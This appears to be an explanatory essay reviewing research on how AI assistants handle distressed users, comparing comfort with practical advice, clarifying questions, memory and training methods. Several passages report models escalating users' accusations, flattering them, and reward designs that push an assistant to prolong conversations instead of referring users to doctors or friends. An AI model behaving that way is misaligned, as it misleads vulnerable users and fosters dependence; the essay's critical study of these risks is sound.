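*I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, includes accounts from two users with very different needs. One gave ChatGPT the full background to a complicated problem and felt it gave better advice than anyone they knew. The other, feeling very low, typed only a sentence like "I'm useless" and was surprised by how kind the reply was. These are only two accounts, but the advice probably depended on facts about the user's life, while the kindness evidently helped without them.

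### Venting and asking for advice

People often signal the kind of help they want through how they write. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Escalates Distress*, collected 178,858 Reddit posts by 14,040 people who had each posted in both venting and advice forums. The differences between the two sets of posts therefore can't come from the forums attracting different people.

People used more all-or-nothing words, such as "everyone" and "never", and expressed more anger, anxiety and stress when venting. When seeking advice, they were more tentative, reasoned more about causes, and used words like "should", "how" and "wondering". The exhausted user's message has no all-or-nothing words and no question, so its style is little help in telling whether the user wants to vent or get advice.

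The researchers then tested whether a model detects the difference. They took 1,500 posts of each kind, leaving out any that contained words like "vent" or "advice", and gave them to GPT-5.3, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The model answered each post once with no persona, once as a friend and once as a therapist. GPT-5.3 also scored the resulting 9,000 replies from 0 to 4 on each of six features, which fell into two groups.

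| Regulation (helps the user feel steadier) | Escalation (may intensify the distress) |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's feelings | Endorses the user's interpretation of events |
| Offers another way to see the situation | Takes the user's side in a moral dispute |
| Steadies the user's emotions | Amplifies the user's emotions |

"Anyone would be worn out by two jobs" is an example of regulation, and "Your manager obviously doesn't care what happens to you" is an example of escalation. A reply can contain both, and the regulation and escalation totals were only weakly correlated (r = 0.13).

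Replies generally scored much higher on regulation than on escalation. Replies to venting posts scored 0.55 points higher on escalation than replies to posts seeking advice, and the increase in regulation was about one point larger than that. The friend persona raised escalation by 0.50 points, and by a further 0.33 when the user was venting. The therapist persona lowered it by 0.38 points, and by a further 0.19 when the user was venting.

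The model adjusted its replies to the kind of help people seemed to want. It used more words like "feel" and "listen" when people vented, and more words like "tips" and "suggest" when they asked for advice. But it also echoed the absolute, accusing tone of the venting posts, which could make an angry user angrier.

Ordinary raters may not notice escalation. Two researchers with expertise in psychology scored 20 of the replies, and their escalation scores agreed closely with the model's (a weighted κ of 0.81). When 68 members of the public scored 102 replies, agreement on escalation was only 0.24. They also showed no significant preference for any persona, and on average they didn't much want any of the replies (1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4). If raters like these supply the preference data, a reward model is unlikely to learn to avoid escalation.

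GPT-5.3 both wrote and scored the replies, and the expert check was small. Chi and colleagues also studied only first replies and did not measure how anyone felt afterwards, so it isn't certain that replies with high escalation scores make people feel worse.

### Comfort in place of help, and help in place of comfort

An assistant can misjudge whether a user wants comfort or practical help. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) tested 18 models on 230 invented situations and scored the replies with a "deletion test". The rater mentally removes every sentence that only comforts the user, then judges whether the rest is a complete answer.

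In one example, a frightened user has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A good reply acknowledges the fear, then tells the user to claim unemployment benefits today, work out their monthly spending and check their options before cancelling health insurance. A poor reply tells them to take time to process the news and reach out to friends, which offers comfort but almost nothing else.

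Ariel and Laban wrote 130 of the situations around a fact that makes the obvious answer wrong, such as a deadline that has passed. In these, comfort displaced the help in 0% of the best model's replies and 37.7% of the worst model's. In 35 other situations the user needed only comfort, and the worst model gave unrequested problem-solving 41.9% of the time. Some models that almost never made the first mistake often made the second, so making an assistant more practical won't necessarily make it better at listening.

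In these failures, the user's message either stated the important fact or gave enough detail to infer it, so missing information was not the cause. Giving a model more details about the user will help only if the model uses them.

Preference training seems to have reduced this problem in at least one model. In situations that combined distress with a practical obstacle, OLMo-2 gave comfort in place of help in 52.3% of replies after supervised fine-tuning and 13.8% after DPO.

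The failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Ariel and Laban chose situations that could cause at least one leading model to make the mistake. They scored the replies themselves, though without knowing which model had written each one. Outside raters who scored 191 of the replies largely agreed with them (a weighted κ of 0.82 for how much comfort displaced help).

Newer models also respond to very different messages in similar ways. Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, wrote 54 messages that ranged from raw venting to practical requests and gave them to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 162 replies, 89.5% acknowledged or validated the message, and 84.6% contained suggestions focused on emotions. Suggestions were so common that the models probably gave them in reply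 to some messages that were only venting.

A prompt can make a model consider what the user wants by asking it to write down its guess. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to estimate separate probabilities that the user is seeking emotional support, information and guidance, or practical assistance. All three can be high at once, which suits the exhausted user, who may want both sympathy and advice. If the estimates are uncertain, the assistant has a reason to ask the user.

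### How people prepare the ground for advice

Research on advice between friends suggests that what comes before the advice matters. The communication researcher Bo Feng proposed that a helper should offer emotional support, then ask about the problem and analyse it, before advising. Feng tested this order in *When Should Advice Be Given?* (2014) with 572 students in the United States and 540 in China. Each student imagined having failed an important exam or wanting a raise in an underpaid part-time job, then read a conversation in which a friend advised them.

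The conversation had eleven versions, covering every order of the three steps, with all three included or with one or both of the first two left out. The advice was the same in every version. Students rated its quality and how likely they would be to follow it, both from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Other step | Advice after the step | Advice before the step | Step left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advice | Emotional support | 5.74 | 5.49 | 5.15 |
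| Quality of advice | Inquiry and analysis | 5.76 | 5.15 | 5.21 |
| Intention to follow it | Emotional support | 5.31 | 4.93 | 4.81 |
| Intention to follow it | Inquiry and analysis | 5.28 | 4.96 | 4.82 |

Asking about the problem helped only if the friend asked before giving advice. If the friend asked afterwards, students rated the advice about as highly as if the friend had never asked. Offering support and then asking also scored about half a point higher on both outcomes than asking and then offering support.

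These gains can't come from better advice, because the advice never changed. The students apparently valued it more when the friend had taken an interest first. When an assistant asks a question, the answer can also change what it recommends. Feng's experiment could not measure that possible benefit, so it could underestimate how much good questions help.

However, the students were imagining a conversation in which they had made it clear that they didn't know what to do, and the gains were small. Feng's earlier study, in 2009, found no benefit from inquiry. Similarly, *Advisor Interaction Goals and Verbal Messages* reports that people rated advisers as more helpful when the advisers were more intent on solving the problem, but not when they were more intent on getting the other person to open up.

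The evidence for emotional support is somewhat stronger because it includes real conversations. In *The Influence of Emotional Support Quality on Advice Evaluation and Outcomes* (2017), 228 people discussed a current problem with a friend. Better emotional support made the friend's advice seem more polite, which improved how people responded to it.

People seldom offer support, analysis and advice in that order, at least in writing. *Identifying sequences of advice-giving in online military discussion forums* examined 916 supportive messages and found the full sequence in only 1% of replies. A model that learned to comfort people from forum posts would have had few examples of it.

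An assistant also needs to know the user's constraints. According to *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, a dissertation based on similar imagined conversations, advice was more effective when the adviser explained why it was feasible and addressed its limitations. An assistant can't honestly tell the overworked employee that talking to their manager is feasible unless it knows something about the manager.

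### How much personal details improve a reply

In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's replies improve when it is given information about the user. Their test, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, careers and relationships, half taken from Reddit and half artificial. In one, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Six models answered each question twice, once with a profile of the user and once without. A profile can have ten fields: age, gender, marital status, profession, economic situation, education, physical health, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotion.

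GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on its sensitivity to risks in the user's situation, its empathy, and its fit with the user's circumstances. The researchers call the average of these three scores a safety score. GPT-4o always had the user's full profile, even when the model that wrote the reply did not. The scores therefore measure how well a reply suits a particular person, which is broader than whether it is dangerous.

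With the profile, the average score rose from 2.79 to 4.00, closing slightly more than half of the gap to a perfect score. Wu and colleagues report the rise as a 43.2% improvement, but that percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1.

GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings on 350 cases, but two features of the test probably favoured the replies written with profiles. One of the three scores rewards a reply for fitting the profile. A judge that can see the profile may also reward a reply for merely mentioning the user's age or job, even if the advice would suit anyone. The scores also don't measure whether the advice would have helped, because nobody in the profiles received it.

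The ten fields would also leave out much of what matters to the exhausted user. "Married" doesn't reveal a newborn, "accountant" doesn't reveal that a colleague has left, and the health field can't include undiagnosed sleep apnoea. Current emotion was one of the most useful fields in PENGUIN, but the exhausted user has already said how they feel. A tailored reply needs details about this problem more than general facts about the person.

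Filling in ten fields would be tedious, so Wu and colleagues also developed RAISE, a method that needs only a few. Before anyone uses the system, a program finds and stores the order of fields that improves the reply fastest for each sample question. When a user asks a question, RAISE looks up similar stored questions and uses their orders as a guide. After each answer, the model decides whether it has enough information to reply or should request another field.

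| Method | Average score | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reply immediately | 2.86 | 0 |
| Ask until the model judges that it knows enough | 3.56 | 2.5 |
| The same, with a planned order of questions (full RAISE) | 3.77 | 2.7 |

The full method raised the score by 31.6%, and about three quarters of that gain remained without the planned question order. So most of the benefit came from asking questions at all and stopping at a sensible point. Two or three answers also gave a large part of the benefit of the entire profile.

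The researchers assumed that every question burdens the user equally, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Asking someone's age is very different from asking whether they have ever harmed themselves. The answers also came from prepared profiles rather than live users, who might tire of the questions or close the window.

### Remembering earlier conversations

An assistant with memory may not have to ask, because the user may have mentioned the cause weeks ago. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a test of long-term emotional support in which people reveal their problems in pieces over several months. In one example, a person feels overwhelmed by their sister's engagement. The reason is clear only to someone who remembers the person's recent breakup.

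In the same way, an assistant might remember that the exhausted user complained in the spring about a colleague leaving. That would make the second job a much more likely explanation for the exhaustion than the others, though it wouldn't be proof.

Old information can also mislead an assistant. *FTA-Mem* (2026), which proposes a memory system for long conversations, warns that incorrect, outdated or over-interpreted memories may persist and influence later replies. One of its sample memories records that a person has friends but feels those friends are too busy to talk. This could stop being true within a week, and an assistant still relying on it months later might not suggest calling a friend when that would be the best advice.

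Checking a memory is therefore safer than assuming it is still true. The user can answer "Are you still covering for the colleague who left?" in a word and correct the assistant if it is wrong. The question also shows the user what the assistant has stored, which matters because people may not expect a remark from last spring to come up again.

### When a question is worth asking

An assistant should ask a question if the expected improvement in its reply is greater than the cost to the user. Let P(c) be the probability of cause c given what the user has written, and V(a, c) the value of reply a when the cause is c. If the assistant replies immediately, the best it can expect is

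value now = the highest, over all replies a, of Σ P(c) V(a, c),

where Σ adds up over the causes. If it asks first, it can choose a different reply for each answer s:

value after asking = Σ P(s) × (the highest, over all replies a, of Σ P(c | s) V(a, c)).

Here the outer sum runs over the possible answers, and P(c | s) is the probability of the cause once the user has given answer s. If k is the cost of the question, the assistant should ask when

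value after asking − value now > k.

In the earlier example, a tailored reply was worth 1 if it fitted the cause and 0 if it didn't, and the stock list was worth 0.2. Suppose asking a question reduces the value of the reply by 0.1. If the assistant doesn't ask, it does best by guessing one of the three equally likely causes and tailoring its reply to that guess, which is worth 0.33 on average.

| Question | New parent | Sleep apnoea | Two jobs | Value after asking | Improvement |
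|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you feeling stressed?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.33 | 0 |
| "Do you snore?" | No | Yes | No | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| "What changed around the time this started?" | We had a baby | Nothing | A colleague left | 1 | 0.67 |

The question about stress can't improve the advice, though it sounds caring, because everyone would give the same answer. The question about snoring can identify one cause but can't distinguish between the other two. Asking what changed distinguishes all three, so it is more useful for the same effort.

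The rule also determines when the assistant should stop asking questions. If the user has already written that they are doing two jobs, the probability that this is the cause might be 95%. Advice about the manager is then worth 0.95, and even a perfect question about the cause could add only 0.05, too little to justify asking it. The assistant might still usefully ask whether the manager is approachable.

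These numbers are invented, and no assistant can calculate the true value of its advice. But it can apply a simpler version of the rule by checking whether its reply would differ across the likely answers.

### The exhausted user, asked one question

The assistant might reply to the exhausted user, "I'm sorry, that sounds hard. Since it's gone on for weeks, it's worth booking a doctor's appointment now. Did anything change around the time it started?" This follows Feng's order by putting support before inquiry, but it includes one piece of advice early because that advice suits all three users and waiting could be harmful.

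If the user says they had a baby in August, the assistant can say that the tiredness makes sense. To learn the user's constraints, it can ask whether anyone could look after the baby one night a week. If nobody can, it can discuss lighter duties at work.

A user with sleep apnoea might reply, "Nothing changed. I sleep eight hours and still wake up tired." That answer makes stock advice about going to bed earlier seem unlikely to help, though it doesn't establish the cause, since someone with anaemia or depression could give the same answer. The assistant can ask about snoring, and suggest that the user describe the problem to the doctor in those words and ask about a sleep test.

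An overworked employee who is also doing a departed colleague's job would probably mention that the colleague left. The assistant could then ask, "Would it be safe to show your manager a list of the duties from both jobs and ask which can wait?" If the user is on probation and afraid to complain, they might do better to present the list as a request for help setting priorities.

When an assistant asks what is causing their distress, some users will reply, "I don't know, I just needed to tell someone." They have told the assistant what kind of help they want, so it should stop looking for solutions and listen.

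### Objections to asking

Answering questions takes effort, and exhausted people have little to spare. Some people also don't want to be questioned. *Understanding #vent Channels on Discord* (2024), a study of chat channels where people go to complain, found that being asked for the reason behind a problem helped some people, while others only wanted to vent. Unrequested advice made some feel that nobody was listening. The blog post *Support vs Advice & Holding Off Solutions* points out that advice can sound like criticism to a person who wants support.

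This is a good argument against asking a series of questions, and against instructing an assistant to ask as often as possible, since ChatGPT 3.5 asked more often than people do when researchers told it to ask. It is a weaker argument against a single open question such as "What changed?", which lets people who want to vent tell their story and which they can ignore. "Do you want ideas, or would you rather just talk?" is useful when the user's wishes are unclear, but it can sound like a form to fill in if it comes before any sympathy.

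A question can also draw out private information. If the assistant asks about changes at home, the user may mention an illness, a pregnancy or a violent partner, and a company may store what they wrote. *FTA-Mem* notes this risk for long-term memory and recommends telling users clearly when memory is on. An open question lets users decide how much to reveal, whereas a direct question about their mental health is awkward to decline. The assistant doesn't need details that wouldn't change its advice, so it can help the new parent without knowing the baby's name or date of birth.

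Finally, asking questions can delay help. If the user's message suggests immediate danger, the assistant should give urgent help before asking about the cause. Otherwise, the main risk is that the user never answers.

Adding a provisional suggestion to the question reduces that risk. In the worked example, if the user answers the question about what changed with probability p, asking alone is worth p − 0.1, which beats an immediate guess only if p is above 43%. If the assistant adds a general suggestion worth 0.2 to anyone who doesn't answer, the total is p + 0.2(1 − p) − 0.1, and p needs to be above only 29%. The suggestion should be short, though, because a user who gets half a dozen tips may never reach the question at the end.

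## How training could reward tailored replies

To get an assistant to ask the exhausted user what changed and then use the answer, developers have to reward that behaviour in training. Ordinary preference data rarely reward it, because raters judge a reply before the user has answered it, usually know little about the user, and don't find out whether the advice helped. Researchers have tried to correct each of these problems, mostly with simulated users.

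### Judging a question by what follows

One correction is to postpone the judgement until the user has answered. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* tests this on factual questions, many of them ambiguous, such as one that uses the word "football". The researchers simulate several users who ask the same question but expect different answers. A model proposes some clarifying questions and a direct answer. The simulated users answer each clarifying question according to what they meant, and the model then gives each user a final answer.

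A clarifying question's score is the share of users who then get the answer they expected. Every user gets the same direct answer, so its score is the share who expected that answer. The higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one in the data, and a tie goes to the direct answer.

If a developer did this for the exhausted user, with one simulated user for each of the three causes, advice for a new parent would suit only one of them, while "What changed around the time this started?" could lead to good advice for all three. The labels would then match the earlier calculation, in which a question scores higher once the user has answered it. If the user had already mentioned doing two jobs, the question and direct advice about the manager would score equally, and the model would learn to give the advice immediately.

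The researchers trained three small models. The F1 scores below measure how well the models' final answers matched the full set of answers users expected. A perfect score is 100.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then DPO with single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
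| Always asks, then DPO with look-ahead labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO with look-ahead labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows. Both use DPO on the same candidate questions, but one uses single-turn labels from an ordinary reward model and the other uses look-ahead labels. Training on the look-ahead labels gave scores 4.4 to 5.6 points higher, which is good evidence that single-turn judgement is a poor way to identify useful questions.

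Teaching a model when to ask was harder. The models that could choose asked a clarifying question 56–61% of the time and scored well below those that always asked. The Llama 2 version's choices matched people's judgments about which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices made at the same rate.

The method also relies on simulated users who know which answer they want. The user with sleep apnoea doesn't know the cause of their exhaustion, and there is no short correct answer to compare the advice with. A developer could write cases with a hidden cause and ask doctors or therapists what good advice would include, but this would take much more work than reusing a set of factual questions.

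### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply the same idea to longer conversations. Let h be the conversation so far, m the assistant's next reply, f a possible continuation and g the user's goal. The reward for the reply is

reward(m) = average, over simulated continuations f, of R(h, m, f; g).

The reward, R, is a score for the whole conversation. It equals a measure of task success plus a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, minus a penalty for the amount of text. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user, and simulating two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and cost.

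In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply makes several assumptions and writes the program immediately, while the other first asks what the user prefers. A language model judging immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply, although its program was wrong for this user. The look-ahead reward strongly favoured the second. This is a single example, but it shows that a model used as a rater can have the same bias against questions as a human rater.

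The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to help with documents, code and mathematics. The trained model's task scores were on average 18.5% higher than those of the same model prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains were small: accuracy in mathematics rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, the trained model asked for clarification 52.8% of the time, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it also asked for clarification on 27.7% of the clear questions, up from 9.6%.

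In a study with 201 people who wrote blog posts, creative pieces or personal statements, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. The version that had only been prompted to ask questions was slower than both, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same ones. A participant also said CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given. That might only slightly annoy someone writing a blog post, but an exhausted parent who has to mention the baby twice could reasonably conclude that the assistant isn't listening.

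Several projects from 2026 develop this approach:

- *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) estimates a reward for each turn instead of one for the whole conversation. In a mathematics tutoring example, the assistant's first reply consistently received the highest reward, which the researchers connect with resolving ambiguity early.
- *DiscoverLLM* (2026) simulates users who discover what they want during the conversation. This is closer to the exhausted user, who may not know whether they want advice.
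- *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to revise its reply by anticipating how the user will respond. Its reward deducts for the number of turns and the length of messages, so a question has to be worth the user's effort.

All of these methods require a way to judge whether a conversation went well. For documents, Wu and colleagues could compare the result with an existing article, but no similar reference exists for a conversation with someone who is tired and failing at work.

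### Simulated users who are too cooperative

Simulated users may also be easier to please than real ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. The simplest simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

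Language models then scored the assistants' conversations with each kind of simulated user, on a scale converted here to 0–100.

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-played user | Trained with user based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Based on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-played user. The difference appears only with the more realistic user, who tends to withhold information and be ambiguous.

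The difference also appeared in a study of 283 people doing writing tasks. The assistant trained with role-played users won 50.6% of comparisons against the original assistant, no better than chance, while the one trained with the more realistic user won 58.1%. One participant who preferred the latter's reply described the other assistant's as "more generic and repetitive."

This casts some doubt on CollabLLM, which also used a role-played user, but doesn't overturn its results. CollabLLM did better with real people than the model it was trained from, on similar writing tasks. The two projects also used different assistants and rewards. CollabLLM's participants rated one assistant over a whole conversation, whereas Suh and colleagues asked participants to choose between two replies at every turn, which still meant judging the replies partly too early.

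For distress, the most serious flaw in a cooperative simulator may be that it always answers. In the earlier example, asking a question without giving any advice was worth p − 0.1, where p is the probability that the user answers. With a simulated user who always answers, the question is worth 0.9. If only a quarter of real exhausted users would answer, it is worth 0.15 to them, less than the stock list's 0.2. Training with the simulator would then reward a question that leaves most real users without any advice. A simulator fine-tuned on real conversations could learn how often people leave, although most of those conversations would not be about distress.

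The experiment also partly addresses the problem of hidden context. The models that scored the conversations were told what the simulated user wanted, but the assistant was not. For example, a scoring model told that the user has a newborn can reward advice that suits a new parent, while the assistant has to find out about the baby by asking.

### Separating the kind of support from the wording

Preference training can also discourage the wrong part of a reply. Suppose an assistant sensibly asks the exhausted user a question but words it coldly. If a rater prefers the other reply, training discourages both questions and cold wording.

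*DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using two models. A planner chooses one of eight kinds of support, such as asking a question, reflecting the person's feelings or making suggestions, and a second model writes the reply. Each model is trained on its own preference data.

To create the data, the researchers fine-tuned models on the ESConv support conversations. The models then wrote replies at points where the human supporter's reply was already known. Another language model looked for errors, guided by examples from three psychologists. When the model had chosen an unsuitable kind of support, the example went to the planner. Examples of the following errors went to the writer:

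- lack of empathy, in which the reply doesn't respond to the person's feelings;
- early emotion shift, which includes giving advice before acknowledging those feelings;
- template response, such as "I understand how you feel" with nothing specific to the person.

In every pair, the preferred option was the human supporter's choice or reply. There were 21,370 pairs for the planner and 11,887 for the writer, including 3,600 with an early emotion shift and 3,916 with a template response.

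Three psychology experts preferred the resulting two-model Llama system to a Llama model trained with DPO on both decisions at once, on all four measures. GPT-4.1 mini rated the two-model system lower on helpfulness, at 2.17 out of 5 compared with 2.28. An evaluation based only on those scores would therefore have missed the improvement that the experts saw.

The improvement was limited. At best, 27% of the two-model system's replies were free of errors, about 7 percentage points more than after fine-tuning alone. The filters are also better at catching generic sympathy than generic advice, and would probably miss much of what is wrong with the stock reply to the exhausted user. That reply acknowledges the user's feelings before giving advice, so the advice isn't premature by this definition. It also mentions the user's work, so it may not count as a template.

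Human replies can also be poor models for an assistant. In one example, a person who has no motivation to go to work asks what the supporter does to stay motivated. In the data, a personal story is labelled as the right response and a question as a mistake. A human supporter can tell such a story honestly, but an assistant that learned from this example would have to make one up. The preferred replies were also about 49% longer than the rejected ones, so the writer could have learned to favour length.

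The models trained on both decisions at once asked questions too often, which complicates the earlier evidence that preference training discourages questions. Whether preference training makes an assistant ask more or less therefore depends on the data.

### Inferring what the user needs

In *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy that needs no human raters to create the preference data. A model fine-tuned on ESConv writes a reply to a user in an artificial conversation. It then summarises the user's profile and emotional state from what they have said so far, and rewrites its reply to suit them. DPO uses the rewritten reply as the preferred one and the original as the rejected one. After this training, the model tends to write the improved kind of reply without the extra steps. The researchers then repeat the process with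 the new model.

Fifty undergraduates talked with different versions of the model for at least eight turns and rated them. They rated versions trained this way higher than the fine-tuned model those versions started from, especially on engagement, helpfulness and informativeness. Four graduate students who compared replies during longer conversations also preferred the versions trained this way. The researchers did not calculate how well the raters agreed, so it is hard to know how stable these preferences are.

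This method should help most when the user has given details that the model ignored, as with the simulated client who had hurt their mother. It is less suitable for the exhausted user's single sentence. The model might infer that the user is a conscientious employee under pressure and rewrite its reply to fit, and that reply could be preferred even if the user is a new parent. The researchers filtered out low-quality examples, but they had no real user to correct a wrong inference. A developer could reduce this risk by having the model rewrite its reply as a question whenever several very different summaries fit the conversation.

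### Asking therapists to judge

Therapists are more likely than ordinary raters to notice that a reply gives advice without finding out enough about the user. But in two public projects, therapists mainly checked preference data rather than creating it.

*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) uses synthetic preferences between replies to clients. Two professional psychotherapists judged replies both overall and on several principles to test whether those preferences were sound. The researchers then trained reward models on the data.

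*PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of replies in counselling based on CBT. The preferred reply in each pair comes from the original counsellor and the rejected one from a language model. Three licensed practitioners independently judged 200 of the pairs and chose the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

That agreement is higher than the 71–77% among OpenAI's clinicians, but the tasks were different. The PRMB practitioners chose between two replies, and the researchers had kept only pairs with a moderate difference in quality. The practitioners may also have recognised how a trained counsellor writes. Their agreement is evidence that experts can recognise good CBT, but a user who wants help negotiating with a manager may not want CBT.

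Even therapists who label training data can't know what a user's message leaves out. Their labels could be more useful if they saw the user's circumstances and the next few turns of the conversation, and if they could mark a question as the best reply when the message doesn't contain enough information.

Therapists' time is expensive, so some developers use models instead. *PSY-STEP* (2026) trains a counselling model on preferences from conversations with a simulated client. An evaluator model scores qualities such as empathy and how closely replies follow the plan. This produces data cheaply but carries the risks of both simulated users and model judges.

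### Rewarding how a simulated user feels

Another approach is to reward an assistant when the user feels better. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, do this with simulated users, each with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulated user works out how it feels and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward for the assistant is

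final emotion score / 100.

The researchers call this reward "verifiable" because it follows from explicit reasoning about the simulated user. But a language model simulates the user's feelings, so this is a much weaker check than running a program or comparing an answer with a known solution. The researchers do cite evidence that the scores correlate strongly with established psychological measures.

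Training on 500 scenarios that included emotional struggles and academic stress raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 13.3 to 79.2, close to GPT-4o's 79.9. By default, though, the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in both training and testing. Suh and colleagues' results with role-played users show how misleading that can be, so the gain may overstate the improvement that real users would notice.

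The model that scored 79.2 had to think through its reply before writing it. Without this step, models tended to settle on "safe, generic replies" such as "You're not alone", although the best of them scored 68.3. Rewarding a model for making a simulated user feel better can therefore still produce generic sympathy. Requiring the model to think first helped, perhaps because it had to consider the person's situation.

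The reward could also encourage flattery, since the overworked employee might feel much better if the assistant confirmed their suspicions about the manager. OpenAI's April 2025 update shows that training partly on real users' approval doesn't prevent flattery, and a simulated user may be even less likely to notice it. The training prompt also instructed these models to improve their "friend's" mood or make the relationship closer. Rewarding closeness creates an incentive for the assistant to keep the user talking when it would be better to send them to a doctor, a manager or an actual friend.

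A newer proposal, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trains simulated users to evaluate every assistant turn from their own point of view. These evaluations could identify which reply helped or annoyed the user more precisely than a final score can. They would still measure immediate reactions, so the incentive to flatter would remain.

### Rewarding how people fare later

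The most direct solution would be to reward replies that leave people better off days or weeks later. A developer could ask for users' consent, send them a short questionnaire after three weeks, and link their answers to the original conversation.

Turning those answers into preference data would be difficult, because each user receives only one of the possible replies. If the new parent feels better after three weeks, the advice may have worked, or the baby may have started sleeping through the night. Nobody can observe how the same parent would have felt after receiving the other reply.

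Random assignment solves this problem for averages, but it takes many people. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, using personal information improved later well-being by about 0.05. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a simple comparison needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300 people in each group

to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% threshold. Measuring well-being beforehand, as the trial did, can reduce this number considerably. Even then, the result would show which version of an assistant works better on average, whereas preference training needs judgements about thousands of individual replies.

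Without random assignment, the data would be misleading. Users who explain their circumstances in detail will tend to get more tailored replies, and they may also be those who already understand their problem and have the energy to solve it. Training on their outcomes could reward tailoring for recoveries that would have happened anyway. People who answer the questionnaire may also differ from those who don't, since someone still working two jobs has less time to fill it in.

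The delay is also a problem because preference data work best when the replies come from the model in training or a closely related one, and by the time the outcomes arrive, the developer may have moved on to another model. Tracking outcomes would also reduce users' privacy, because the company would have to keep a record that connects, for example, a complaint about a manager with later information about the user's health and job.

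The developer could get a stronger signal by asking narrower questions as well as general ones about well-being, such as whether the user had found out why they were tired or had been able to follow the advice. A user with sleep apnoea could report having had a sleep test long before treatment made them feel better. But the developer shouldn't reward compliance alone, because the easiest way to increase it is to recommend something trivial, such as drinking more water. Counting return visits as success would be worse, since a user may come back because the assistant helped, because it didn't, or because they have become dependent on it.

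Using outcomes to check the other methods is more realistic. A developer could train one assistant on single-turn labels and another on look-ahead labels, randomly assign consenting users to them, and compare the groups after a few weeks. The developer wouldn't need to label each reply by its outcome, and the results would show whether the cheaper labels had made the assistant more useful or only more pleasant.

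### Tests on people in distress

None of the methods with detailed results has had such a trial. The results for look-ahead labels on factual questions and for emotion rewards come from simulated users. CollabLLM and the experiment on user simulators had hundreds of human participants, but they were writing documents. Psychology experts judged DecoupledESC's replies from outside the conversation. The students who talked to the self-evolving models came closest to real users seeking support. Some may have discussed their own troubles, but the researchers describe them as volunteers with diverse backgrounds, not as people in distress.

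The writing studies still show that training can make an assistant better at working with real people over several turns, but the result could reverse when users describe distress. Someone who wants a good blog post has a reason to answer questions and can see whether the draft has improved. The exhausted user may stop replying after one question, and may like a reply that does nothing about the cause of the exhaustion.
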